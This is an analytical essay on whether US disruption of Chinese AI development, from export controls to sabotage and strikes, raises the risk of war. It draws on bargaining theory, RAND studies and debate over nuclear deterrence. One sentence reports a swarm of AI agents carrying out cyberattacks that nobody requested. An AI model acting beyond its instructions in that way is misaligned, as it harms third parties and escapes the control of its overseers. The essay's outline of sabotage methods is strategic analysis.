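# Whether disrupting foreign AI development to slow global progress could raise the risk of a US-China war

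## What disrupting foreign AI development means and why it is proposed

Disrupting foreign AI development means any deliberate act by one state to slow, damage or stop another state's work on artificial intelligence (AI). Such acts range from refusing to sell computer chips to bombing a data centre. Some proponents fear the technology itself and want the whole world to build it more slowly, while others fear that a rival will build it first. The discussion is nearly always about the United States and China, whose companies make the most capable systems and whose governments have nuclear weapons. The worry is that one of them could cause a war by trying to hold the other back.

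Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. Superintelligence is AI far better than humans at nearly all of these tasks. Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run AI, and also the chips that supply it. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, calls compute "the most important ingredient" for frontier models, meaning the most capable ones of the day. Compute is also the easiest ingredient for outsiders to withhold, because only a handful of factories make advanced chips, while researchers can carry ideas across borders. Tracking means collecting information on a foreign AI programme's chips, data centres, staff, methods and results. A state must track a programme before disrupting it, to know what to withhold or attack, and when.

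Disruption comes in degrees. From the mildest measure to the most severe:

1. Espionage: spies or hackers copy a programme's plans, its methods or its model weights, the learned numbers that let anyone with enough chips run the model. Copying breaks nothing, so on its own this is tracking, but it supplies the targets for everything further down.
2. Export controls: a government forbids its companies to sell the rival advanced chips, the machines that make them, or rented time on chips in a third country. The United States already restricts chip sales to China.
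3. Covert sabotage: a state secretly damages the programme, for example by tampering with chips before delivery or corrupting a training run, and hopes that the victim takes the damage for a fault.
4. Open cyberattack: the attacker uses similar tools without hiding, say by knocking a data centre offline and admitting it.
5. Physical strikes: missiles, drones or commandos destroy data centres, power plants or chip factories, and probably kill people.

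This order reflects how close each measure comes to an act of war, not how much it slows the target. Years of export controls may well slow a country's progress more than destroying one data centre would. A large part of their appeal is that they kill nobody.

The United States and China can each disrupt the other's AI development. FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, warned in 2025 that if Beijing came to believe American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan, attack American interests or disrupt the US AI effort before the American advantage became lasting (cited in Bauschard, 2026, *The Race to What?*).

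### Three aims behind the same acts

A government could impose the same ban on chip sales for different aims, and its aim determines what would persuade it to lift the ban. The table shows, for each of three aims, whether each of three possible outcomes would be enough to persuade it.

| Aim | Both countries stop, with checks | Only the rival stops | Both race on, neck and neck |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
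| Slow AI everywhere for safety | Yes | No | No |
| Keep a national lead | Only if the lead survives | Yes | No |
| Deny a rival a monopoly | Yes | Yes | Yes |

People with the first aim want nobody to build superintelligence until someone knows how to do it safely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) has purely this aim. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of human extinction from AI. The paper proposes that the United States and China lead a group of countries that would cap the size of training runs and restrict the most dangerous research, while people everywhere kept the safe applications they have now. For this aim, American labs are a bigger concern than Chinese labs because they are ahead.

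The second aim, which American officials voice most often, is to stay ahead in AI. Anthropic shares it and holds that democracies must lead in both building and using AI. A mutual halt would serve this aim only if it preserved the existing lead.

The third aim, preventing a monopoly, is the least demanding. A monopoly means that one state alone has AI powerful enough to dictate terms to the rest. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes a belief, common among American policymakers and think tanks, that whoever first reaches something like AGI wins, because the winner will use the advantage for strategic gain. A government that believes this and is behind has good reason to fear the leader, but it can live with an equal rival. The fear of being shut out also underlies Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposed condition in which states hold back from seeking AI dominance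 because rivals would sabotage the attempt. Preventing a monopoly is probably the natural aim for China, since it trails.

The aim of the disruption matters for the risk of war because it determines what the target could offer to make the disruption stop. If the disrupting state wants safety, the target can accept limits that bind both sides. If it wants a lead, the target can offer only to stay behind, and Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not agree to a permanent second place. They propose that Washington be prepared to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a deal in which both countries pace their AI. Throttling China's AI for that purpose would serve safety, but officials in Beijing would see the threat first and would have to guess whether Washington wanted safety or a lead.

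### How a slowdown at home becomes a question about programmes abroad

A country can slow its own laboratories by law. It cannot legislate for anyone else's. Suppose American labs are eight months ahead and then halve their pace, while Chinese labs keep theirs. The gap shrinks by half a month every month and is gone after sixteen. If the American labs stop altogether, it is gone after eight. Either way they give up the same thing, eight months of progress, because the lead is all they have to spend. In symbols, take a lead of L months, an American pace a and a Chinese pace c, each measured in months of normal progress per calendar month. After t months the gap is

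L − (c − a)t.

Someone who wants a to fall and the lead to last has to change c. The formula is too simple in at least one respect, because Chinese developers learn partly from American models, so slowing American development would also slow China's a little. Still, it explains why a debate about the safety of American AI turned so quickly into a debate about China.

Seth (2026) reports in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* that in mid-July 2026 Anthropic was urging tighter export controls. It complained that Chinese rivals were closing the gap through unauthorised distillation, which means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. On 28 July, over a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed the "Pacing the Frontier" statement. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace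 the frontier of automated AI development". OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement. The signatories wanted countries to be able to slow down together, but were not yet asking them to do so. A commentary from the following week, AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026), went further and argued that auditors with full access to the big companies in both countries would be enough to catch cheats, without any futuristic technology.

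Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026. He had changed his mind about slowing down because AI had begun to speed up the building of the next generation of AI, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that act on their own) had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, in an incident that involved Hugging Face, a public repository of AI models. Amodei proposed three steps. Each leading company would give outside evaluators the same access as an employee, which Anthropic immediately committed to do. Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones as far as possible, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking compliance. Training would continue throughout. "Pacing" here means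 giving companies enough time to make each model safe.

Amodei wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used it well. But he thinks democracies should slow only as far as the American lead over China allows, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development* (2026). A lead of some months would not allow a delay of a year or two, so the plan needs a longer lead, and most of his proposals on China would lengthen it. Under the trade measures described in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026), the United States would sell China neither powerful AI chips nor the equipment for making them, and would crack down on smuggling and on remote use of data centres outside China. Amodei also wanted tighter controls on distillation and on the theft of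 model weights. If the government and companies carry these measures out well, he expects them to "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years".

These measures involve trade policy, policing and computer security, and none is sabotage or an attack. They still count as disruption in the broad sense because Amodei's stated purpose is to slow China's progress. His reasons combine the first two aims. He wrote that projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party would run the safety risks that American companies are working to prevent, and that even if they avoided those risks, they could dominate democracies militarily, for instance with AI-driven drones. Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but objects that the claim about military dominance is more assertion than argument. He argues that a better model does not mine minerals or build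 drones, and that a lead on a benchmark may vanish with the next release.

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) followed in November and deals mainly with American legislation, including speed limits on AI that improves itself. On China, he restated his third step, that the United States should pursue coordination on AI safety "while also holding the line on export controls". He praised the White House for setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. He also called a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because he believes authoritarian states must not build the technology first.

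### Answers from Beijing and Washington

Two days after the September essay, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun responded that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance and served nobody's interest, according to BNN Bloomberg's *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026). The day before Guo's response, a senior Chinese security official had published an essay accusing "certain nations" of using their advantage in AI to hinder innovation elsewhere.

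China's Commerce Ministry made a sharper statement on 9 September, three days before Amodei's essay appeared, so it could not have been Beijing's reply to him, as Stan presents it. The ministry was responding to US announcements that accused Chinese companies of distillation on an industrial scale. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports the ministry's argument that distillation is a common and neutral technique that American firms use too, and that the accusations are further proof that Washington wants a monopoly of computing power. The ministry offered talks on equal terms and noted that the two presidents had already agreed to a dialogue on AI. It also promised unspecified "resolute countermeasures" if the United States acted against Chinese AI companies on the pretext of distillation. This matters more for the question of war than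 the quarrel with Amodei does, because a Chinese ministry threatened retaliation over sanctions and similar steps, which, like export controls, are near the mild end of the list above.

Chinese commentators mostly read the slowdown proposal as containment. In Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), the technology policy observer Xiang Ligang called it contradictory because Amodei concedes that pacing AI worldwide would need China's cooperation while asking for restrictions meant to hold China back. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University saw a commercial motive, since free Chinese models compete with Anthropic's paid ones. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) quotes harsher criticism. The industry analyst Ma Jihua predicted that no company would really slow down, because each wants the others to slow while it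 continues its own work. Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese trade institute, thought that Americans expect others to do to them what they would do to others.

*Global Times* is a state newspaper and chose these voices, so they are better evidence of the official line than of what Chinese experts think in private. But the distrust also exists outside state media. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates a personal blog post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese lab DeepSeek, that spread widely in China. Liu regrets the race but sees no way to leave it, since other companies would build the same models anyway. He writes from the trailing side and fears a monopoly. He wants cheap and open AI for everyone, does not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to provide it, and above all does not want Anthropic to control the most advanced systems.

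President Trump rejected the slowdown. Asked on 13 September whether the industry should slow down or face tighter rules, he said that the United States was "leading China in AI", that he intended to keep that lead, and that whoever wins the race "wins", according to a Reuters report cited in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026). The next day he called efforts to limit the technology a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) adds that he considers himself a sufficient guardrail against rogue AI. US House Speaker Mike Johnson ruled out a moratorium because the country would lose its edge. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted AI labs to be accountable for what they create, but also wanted the United States to stay ahead.

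The Chinese commentators are therefore partly right. They are unfair to the employees who signed in July, who asked for an international effort and did not mention a lead in that request. But the people who control American export policy have said publicly that they want an American lead, and several have said they do not want a slowdown. A Chinese official who assumes that a new restriction is meant to protect that lead can quote the American president in support. The incident hotline that the White House set up later in September is some evidence of other motives, but not much compared with the chip controls.

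### Where the two countries stand

At the end of 2026 the United States is ahead in both models and chips, by very different margins. Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, would reach only 4 per cent of Nvidia's total compute in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027, according to an estimate cited by The Decoder in its report on a policy paper Anthropic published in May. Chinese labs can use more compute than this comparison suggests, because they also get American chips. As another rough measure, Bauschard says the United States has more than ten times as many data centres as China, though counts depend on how a data centre is defined.

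The gap in models is much smaller. Qi cites Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, which puts the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 per cent. He also cites a JPMorgan analysis, which found that Chinese models released over the summer, such as Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, came close to the American frontier and were free to download. Benchmarks of released models probably overstate China's position somewhat, since American companies hold stronger models that they have not released. A lag of some months is a fair summary. Each side tends to cite the figure that supports its argument, with Anthropic citing chips and *Global Times* citing models.

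Anthropic says China stays close to the United States in AI, despite having few chips of its own, through smuggled chips, rented American compute in foreign data centres, and distillation. China's Commerce Ministry rejects the claim of industrial-scale distillation as groundless. If Anthropic is right, closing these routes would hurt Chinese developers substantially and give Beijing more reason to retaliate. If Chinese labs owe their position mainly to their own engineering, the same controls would achieve less, and Americans determined to slow China would be tempted by the more severe measures. Both possibilities are worrying because the two countries' nuclear missiles can reach each other's cities.

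### More likely than under which alternative?

By war is meant here open fighting between the armed forces of the two countries, so that a hacked data centre is not yet a war, though it may lead to one. The added war risk of a measure is then a difference between two probabilities:

added war risk = P(war, if the state carries out the measure) − P(war, if it does not).

Most arguments about disruption concentrate on the risk of war if it happens. The risk if it does not happen is at least as hard to estimate, because there are several alternatives. The two countries might race without restraint. The United States might slow down alone. Both might slow down under an agreed limit, with each able to check that the other is complying. Or the current situation might continue, with export controls, spying and some talks, in which case the comparison already includes a good deal of disruption.

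Whether sabotage raises or lowers the risk of war can depend on what it is compared with. Suppose, using invented figures, that a sabotage campaign carries a 4 per cent chance of war over ten years. If the alternative is a verified slowdown with a 1 per cent chance, the campaign adds three percentage points. If the alternative is an unrestrained race with a 6 per cent chance, because the loser might attack at the last moment, the campaign removes two. People who agree on every fact about sabotage may still disagree about whether to recommend it, only because they expect different things to happen without it. The question is therefore what course the United States and China would otherwise take, and whether a particular measure by a particular state would make war between them more likely over a given period than that course would.

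## Fear of a shift in power as a cause of preventive war

A government that hinders a foreign AI programme is trying to change which country will be stronger in a few years. Political scientists have long treated expected shifts in power as a cause of war, because a state that foresees its own decline may prefer to fight while it still has a good chance of winning. An attack made for that reason, when the rival is not about to strike, is called preventive. An example is bombing a factory that will build enemy bombers in five years. A pre-emptive attack, such as bombing a runway where enemy bombers are taking on fuel, is made in the belief that the rival is about to strike.

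Nearly any attack on an AI programme would be preventive, because a model still in training poses no immediate threat. A government worried about the model could wait, negotiate or try to catch up. Theories of preventive war are attempts to explain why it might fight instead.

### Why a deal normally beats a war

James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford University, gave the standard account in his 1995 article *Rationalist Explanations for War*. War destroys lives and wealth that both sides would rather keep. In principle, the two sides could avoid the fighting by agreeing beforehand to something like the settlement it would eventually produce.

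Suppose that states A and B dispute something worth 1 in total, such as territory or influence. A would win a war with probability p. Fighting would cost A an amount a and B an amount b, in the same units. A can then expect p − a from a war, and B can expect 1 − p − b. A peaceful division that gives A the share x, and B the rest, leaves both better off than fighting if

p − a < x < p + b.

Such a division always exists because war brings losses to both sides. In an invented example, the whole prize is worth 100 points, A has a 60 per cent chance of winning it, and each side suffers 15 points of losses from war. A expects 45 points from fighting and B expects 25, so any division that gives A between 45 and 75 points is better for both than war.

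Rational governments may still fail to reach a deal. Fearon thought that some prizes might be hard to divide, though he doubted that this explained many wars. He put more weight on two other obstacles. One is that governments disagree about who would win, since each has secrets about its own strength and a reason to bluff. AI could make this worse, and both sides could go to war expecting to win. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count planes or missiles, and that a country might enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers had already compromised its systems.

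Better information would help with that, but not with Fearon's other obstacle, the commitment problem, in which a state cannot make a believable promise about how it will use its future strength.

### Why the deal can fail when power is shifting

Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) explains how shifts in power can lead to war. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites it as the standard example of bargaining that ends in conflict even though both sides have all the relevant information. A simplified version follows.

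Let A be the declining state and B the rising one. A fraction w of the prize's total value falls in the period before the shift in power, and the remainder falls after it. Once B is stronger, A can expect to keep only a share q of what remains. The most B can do for A in the meantime is to give it everything until the shift, so peace is worth at most w + (1 − w)q to A. If a war now would settle the matter for good, A does better by attacking when

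p − a > w + (1 − w)q.

Rearranging gives

p − q > a + w(1 − q).

The left side is the size of A's expected fall, and the right side is the cost of war to A plus the most B can give A in advance. A large shift makes the left side bigger. A fast shift makes w smaller, so B has less time to buy A off.

Suppose the prize in the example is spread evenly over twenty years, and in two years B will become so strong that A can expect only 20 per cent of everything from then on. B can offer A the whole prize for the first two years, worth 10 points, and A will get 18 of the remaining 90. Peace is therefore worth at most 28 points to A, against 45 from fighting, so A attacks. If the same shift takes ten years, B can offer A the whole prize for those years, worth 50 points, and A will get 10 of the remaining 50. Peace is then worth up to 60 points to A, more than the 45 from war.

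War in the two-year case is wasteful for both sides. B would gladly promise A 40 per cent of everything after the shift. That would give A 46 points in total and B 54, whereas a war would leave B with 25. But even if B is sincere when it makes the promise, it can cut A back to 20 per cent once it is strong, and A knows this in advance.

Patell and Guest explain why AI makes such promises especially hard to believe. They consider "trampling", in which the United States uses a decisive advantage from AI to threaten another country's survival. The penalty for breaking a pledge not to do this might look large today, but it could be trivial compared with what an overwhelmingly powerful country could gain. Leaders also change, and so do their aims, perhaps most of all when dominance is within reach. China would have the same trouble reassuring Washington. Patell and Guest suggest remedies, from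 public pledges to technical limits on the AI, but doubt that these would fully reassure a government certain that the United States was both ahead and hostile.

Dale Copeland's *The Origins of Major War* (2000), the main source of the historical case for taking decline seriously, argues that major wars typically begin when a dominant military power fears deep and unavoidable decline. His best-known example is Germany in 1914, whose leaders believed that Russia would overtake them within a few years. Copeland argues that they chose war for that reason while they could still win it, though historians dispute how deliberate the choice was. The theory is also better at explaining wars than at predicting how often declining powers will start them. Decline probably gives states a motive for war much more often than it leads to war. Britain gave way to the United States around 1900 without a fight,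 and the Soviet Union collapsed without using its thousands of nuclear weapons.

### The conditions for an attack on an AI programme

The most careful application of this reasoning to AI is *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash (2025). Both are researchers at RAND, an American research organisation that does much of its work for the US government. They considered three scenarios and concluded that preventive war is unlikely in absolute terms. They judged an attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI more likely than one to prevent such a monopoly. A retitled version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, keeps both conclusions.

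*Import AI 430*, a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Clark (2025), quotes the four variables the RAND researchers base their judgement on. The table shows which beliefs would push a government towards or away from an attack.

| Variable | Towards an attack | Away from an attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The expected shift in power | AGI will quickly bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, and whoever gets it first will keep them | AI will spread slowly through economies and armed forces, so there is time to catch up |
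| How well an attack would work | The rival's programme depends on a few vulnerable sites | The rival has dispersed, hardened and duplicated its data centres |
| What an attack would cost | The fighting would stay limited | The fighting would grow into a general war |
| Whether conflict is coming anyway | The rival will attack or make excessive demands once it is stronger | The two countries can live with each other |

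To start a preventive war, leaders would need to hold most of the beliefs in the middle column at once. They might "roll the iron dice", in the RAND researchers' phrase, if they thought that the shift would be irreversible and leave them at the mercy of enemies bent on their destruction, and that force could stop it without a general war. A government that lacks any one of these beliefs has a good reason to hold back, which is probably why the overall estimate is low.

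The expected shift corresponds to p − q together with its speed, the cost corresponds to a, and a belief that the rival will be predatory lowers q. The algebra assumes that winning a war stops the rival's rise. This is doubtful for AI, because the researchers and their methods may survive bombing that destroys their buildings.

While the United States leads and nobody has AGI, China has the stronger motive for a preventive attack, because it may face a much stronger rival if it does nothing. The United States wants to keep its lead, but it has little reason to start a war while it is ahead and can withhold chips.

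If the United States got AGI and saw China catching up, its power would be at a temporary peak. Suppose that everything at stake is worth 100 points, and that the monopoly gives the United States a 90 per cent chance of winning a war that would do it 10 points of damage. It would then expect 80 points from fighting. If China will match it in two years and claim half of everything afterwards, peace is worth at most 55 points (10 for the two years and 45 for the rest). The monopolist also knows what its AI can do, whereas a country trying to prevent a monopoly must act on a forecast. This fits Burdette and Demelash's conclusion that the holder of a monopoly is the more likely attacker. But much depends on the assumption of only 10 points of damage, which is believable against a country with nuclear missiles only if AI can protect the attacker from them.

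### Would AI give decisive superiority over a nuclear-armed state?

Several influential writers think superintelligence could sharply shift the balance of power. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a 2024 essay in *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner compares a lead of one to three years in superintelligence with the American-led coalition's advantage in the 1991 Gulf War, when it lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000 Iraqi ones. The comparison leaves out the most important difference, which is that Iraq, unlike China, had no nuclear weapons. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), which proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), argues that superintelligence could give one state a strategic monopoly and upset the nuclear balance.

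In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon argues that the extra wealth and better weapons AGI might bring would not allow its owner to conquer a nuclear-armed rival. He starts from Thomas Schelling's point that nuclear weapons changed war because they let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. His example is North Korea, which has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, yet is quite secure against invasion because of its nuclear forces. The United States has far more warheads, tanks and wealth, but it has not even been able to make North Korea stop building bombs.

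To escape this situation, a state with AGI would need to destroy all of the rival's nuclear weapons in one attack or intercept nearly all of them. Destroying them would mean finding submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried weapons, and hitting them almost simultaneously. Thousands of uncertain steps must go right in an operation that nobody can rehearse. As a rough illustration, if an attack needs a thousand independent steps and each works 99.9 per cent of the time, they all work only about 37 per cent of the time. The attacker could improve these odds with backups, but the defender could add decoys. A cyberattack on the systems that control the weapons would probably disable them only temporarily, and the defender can disconnect those systems from outside networks.

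Fearon thinks a near-perfect defence is even harder. Missiles can change course at random, decoys can overwhelm interceptors, and a desperate state could smuggle small bombs into the attacker's cities. Russia has already developed Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo, in response to American missile defence. Fearon accepts that AGI might make a first strike somewhat more promising, and that the arms race to restore deterrence would also be dangerous. He also expects that AGI could help a country seize or hold territory that is not vital to a nuclear-armed opponent, and mentions a Chinese attack on Taiwan as a case where better targeting might matter.

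On this view, AGI is unlikely to produce a sudden leap in military power large enough to justify "present-day panic" or an attack. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an analysis by the think tank IAPS, likewise counts nuclear deterrence as a reason to doubt that superintelligence would give the United States a decisive advantage. It adds that if AI took months or years to reach superintelligence, China would probably have time to notice and respond.

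Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. Viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, and biological warfare is now a real danger. People who ask whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power might be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. This is a fair objection to anyone who claims certainty. But Fearon had already answered part of it by noting that if we can assume AGI has any power the laws of physics allow, no policy can protect against it, except perhaps destroying all AI work everywhere at once. The reply gives a reason to assign some probability to a disarming strike, but it does not establish how much.

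Another reply accepts most of Fearon's technical argument but questions its relevance, because nuclear deterrence depends on what frightened people believe about the weapons. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that AI could make it easier to find submarines and missiles and to disable command systems quickly, and that the mere impression of such abilities might be enough to undermine deterrence. Each nuclear power would then have to take ambiguous signs of an attack seriously and keep its weapons closer to launch readiness. This pressure may be stronger for China than for Russia, because China has a smaller arsenal and its strategists stress that China and the United States must remain vulnerable to each other even though their forces are unequal.

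Fearon makes the stronger argument about what AI could do to a well-prepared nuclear state, at least for AI that humans can describe. But his conclusion helps keep the peace only as far as people in Beijing and Washington accept it. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the RAND collection, centres his analysis on belief. Miles Brundage, who also contributed, warns that a state which thinks its deterrent is about to fail may feel an "imperative to strike first".

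### Do leaders expect such a shift?

Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that AI would lead to preventive war. Superintelligence is still theoretical, and policymakers with no experience of it are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not eliminate a rival's programme, and strikes on data centres would mean attacking a nuclear power. Rendall and colleagues also find it hard to imagine either government going to war to stop activity that looks harmless. China also does not talk or behave in public as though it were racing to superintelligence. They cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI risk researcher, who concludes that people linked to the United States created and spread nearly all of the story that China is in such a race.

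During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles. Leaders might accept such a risk again if the alternative were a rival's decisive advantage, especially if the rival's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly. An AI race would also add to the existing tension over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

The prospect of AI shifting the balance of power is becoming harder to dismiss as science fiction. Amodei wrote openly in a September essay that AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors, and President Trump says that whoever wins the AI race wins. Neither statement shows that a government is considering war. Trump might mean only commercial success. His administration loosened controls on selling capable chips to China, including Nvidia's H200, which a leader who believed that AI would give the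 winner a decisive advantage would be unlikely to do.

How confident would a government have to be before it attacked? Patell and Guest separate three things that an American rival might doubt: that a decisive advantage is possible at all, that the United States is on track to get one, and that it would use one to trample others. Return to the two-year example, with China as A. Assume that if the shift does not happen, or the United States does not exploit it, A keeps 60 per cent of everything afterwards. If r is the probability of the bad outcome, peace is worth at most

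10 + 90 × [0.2r + 0.6(1 − r)] = 64 − 36r

points. Fighting is worth 45, so A prefers it only when r is above about 53 per cent. Now let China's leaders put the chance that a decisive advantage is possible at 80 per cent, the chance that the United States will get it if so at 60 per cent, and the chance that it would then use it against them at 80 per cent. Multiplying gives 38 per cent, and A waits. Modest doubts on each point add up to a strong reason for patience.

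The result depends even more on how much damage war does. If war takes 40 points from A instead of 15, fighting is worth only 20, and A prefers peace (at least 28 points) even when it is certain of the bad outcome. A nuclear war would do far more damage than that. So the risk comes from leaders who expect a decisive shift and believe they can keep the fighting small.

Clark observes that the RAND findings create a dilemma for AI policy specialists who want governments to take AI seriously, because leaders who understand how powerful the technology may become are also more likely to consider force. Anyone who persuades Washington that Chinese AI is dangerous enough to sabotage will also show Beijing how much American AI might matter.

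Researchers also disagree about whether slower progress would calm such fears. According to the bargaining account it should, because a gradual shift in power leaves more time for deals. Sarah Kreps, writing in the same collection as Fearon, thinks the greater danger is a long period in which nobody knows how far a rival has got, and suggests that a faster and more transparent race could be more stable. Brundage disagrees and thinks speed itself is destabilising, because competitors cut corners. Kreps's point has some force against disruption in particular, because covert sabotage would slow AI while making it harder for each side to tell how far the other has got.

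### How racing and disruption can provoke an attack

Some Americans fear a Chinese monopoly on superintelligence and propose that the United States race to build it first. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman 2024) argues that the assumptions behind this proposal undermine it. The proposal assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care above all about survival. If both assumptions are true, China and Russia would rationally see an American project as a threat to their existence, so a race meant to protect national security could provoke them to attack the project before it was finished. The paper calls such an attack "preemptive", but it is preventive in the sense used here.

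The United States' nuclear weapons might not deter a rival from attacking. The United States would also want to avoid a nuclear exchange, so a rival might judge that it could use conventional weapons or cyberattacks to destroy enough data centres and chip factories to remove the American lead, while still keeping the war limited. The prospect of avoiding nuclear weapons might make an attack more tempting. In one war game, countries that were falling behind regularly turned to military force.

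Katzke and Futerman see only three ways in which the United States could race without a serious risk of this:

- Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence would mean. But then they would not be racing, and the United States would have no reason to race either.
- It might hide its progress. This is unlikely to work for a project that uses so much electricity and so many chips and people, and if its secrets do leak, rivals can copy the results and keep pace.
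- China might think its own chance of winning good enough that an attack was not worth the risk. That requires a very close race, which would leave the United States no spare time to make its AI safe.

The argument is explicitly conditional. If Fearon is right about nuclear deterrence, superintelligence gives no decisive advantage, and the cases for racing and for attacking both become much weaker. The argument is therefore strongest against people who say both that AI will dominate the world and that racing is safe. It also requires the attacker to believe that a limited strike would be enough, which is hard to believe when copies of a model may exist in many places.

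Katzke and Futerman conclude that both countries would do best under mutual restraint, provided that each could trust the other to keep to it. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a RAND study that models the contest as a formal game, reaches a more pessimistic result. In the game, when the United States and China choose only once and care only about winning, they sabotage each other. Root finds conditions for cooperation after adding dangers to both sides, such as misuse and AI that does not do what its makers intend. The two results differ largely because Katzke and Futerman include those shared dangers from the start.

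The race is fairly close at present, with the best Chinese models some months behind the best American ones. On Katzke and Futerman's reasoning, this closeness is one reason for China to be patient, and successful disruption would remove it. Patell and Guest similarly note that a rival may tolerate an American advantage that it expects to be temporary. China might still expect this if chip controls merely delayed it, but not if it thought they would keep it behind permanently, and Amodei has publicly said that he expects his measures to widen the American lead significantly.

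In the example above, China's leaders thought that the United States had a 60 per cent chance of getting a decisive advantage if one was possible. Suppose that a successful American campaign of disruption raises this to 90 per cent and changes nothing else. The probability of the bad outcome rises from 38 to 58 per cent, which is above the 53 per cent threshold. The campaign's success has therefore given China a reason to fight that it did not have before.

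A US campaign to disrupt Chinese AI development would make an American attack less likely, since a government confident of its lead has less to fear from waiting. It might also weaken China's ability to fight. Disruption that held both countries to roughly the same pace would not lead either to expect permanent inferiority. The danger is greatest when disruption convinces the target that it will never catch up, but leaves it strong enough to attack and hopeful that the war would stay small.

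## Tracking a rival's AI programme and the risk of misjudging it

A government's fear that a rival is about to pull permanently ahead depends on what it believes is happening inside the rival's laboratories. Satellite photographs of a data centre do not show which ideas its owner is testing there. The United States and China therefore judge each other's AI largely from indirect signs, plus whatever their spies can get.

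| What outsiders can observe | How | What they still do not know |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chip purchases | Trade records, sellers' accounts, informants | How many more chips the developer has smuggled in or rented abroad |
| Power supply and buildings | Satellite images, planning documents | Whether the machines train new models, run experiments or serve customers |
| Hiring and public statements | Job advertisements, research papers, interviews | Whether the work is succeeding |
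| Released models | Direct testing | How good the unreleased models are |

Training methods, unreleased models and how much AI speeds up a developer's own research are mostly hidden, though public statements give some clues. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that the Chinese company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement (AI building better AI) "a very plain idea". An American analyst could take the Zhipu remark as a warning or as advertising.

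Officials can overlook even public information about a rival's progress. In January 2025 the Chinese lab DeepSeek released R1, a model that rivalled American ones at much lower cost, partly because of better algorithms. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) cites a report that senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised. Yet a few weeks before the release, DeepSeek had published a paper describing the model underlying R1 and its low training cost.

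### Anthropic seen from outside and from inside

Two disclosures in late 2026 suggest how much outsiders can miss, even about an American company that publishes a lot. On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), released the company's record of pretraining loss in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training. Kaplan and his colleague Sam McCandlish also disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Outsiders had usually overestimated how much computation the models' training took.

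Kaplan attributes most of the recent gains in capability to better algorithms. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, adds his view that a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without using more than 10²⁶ operations in any single training run.

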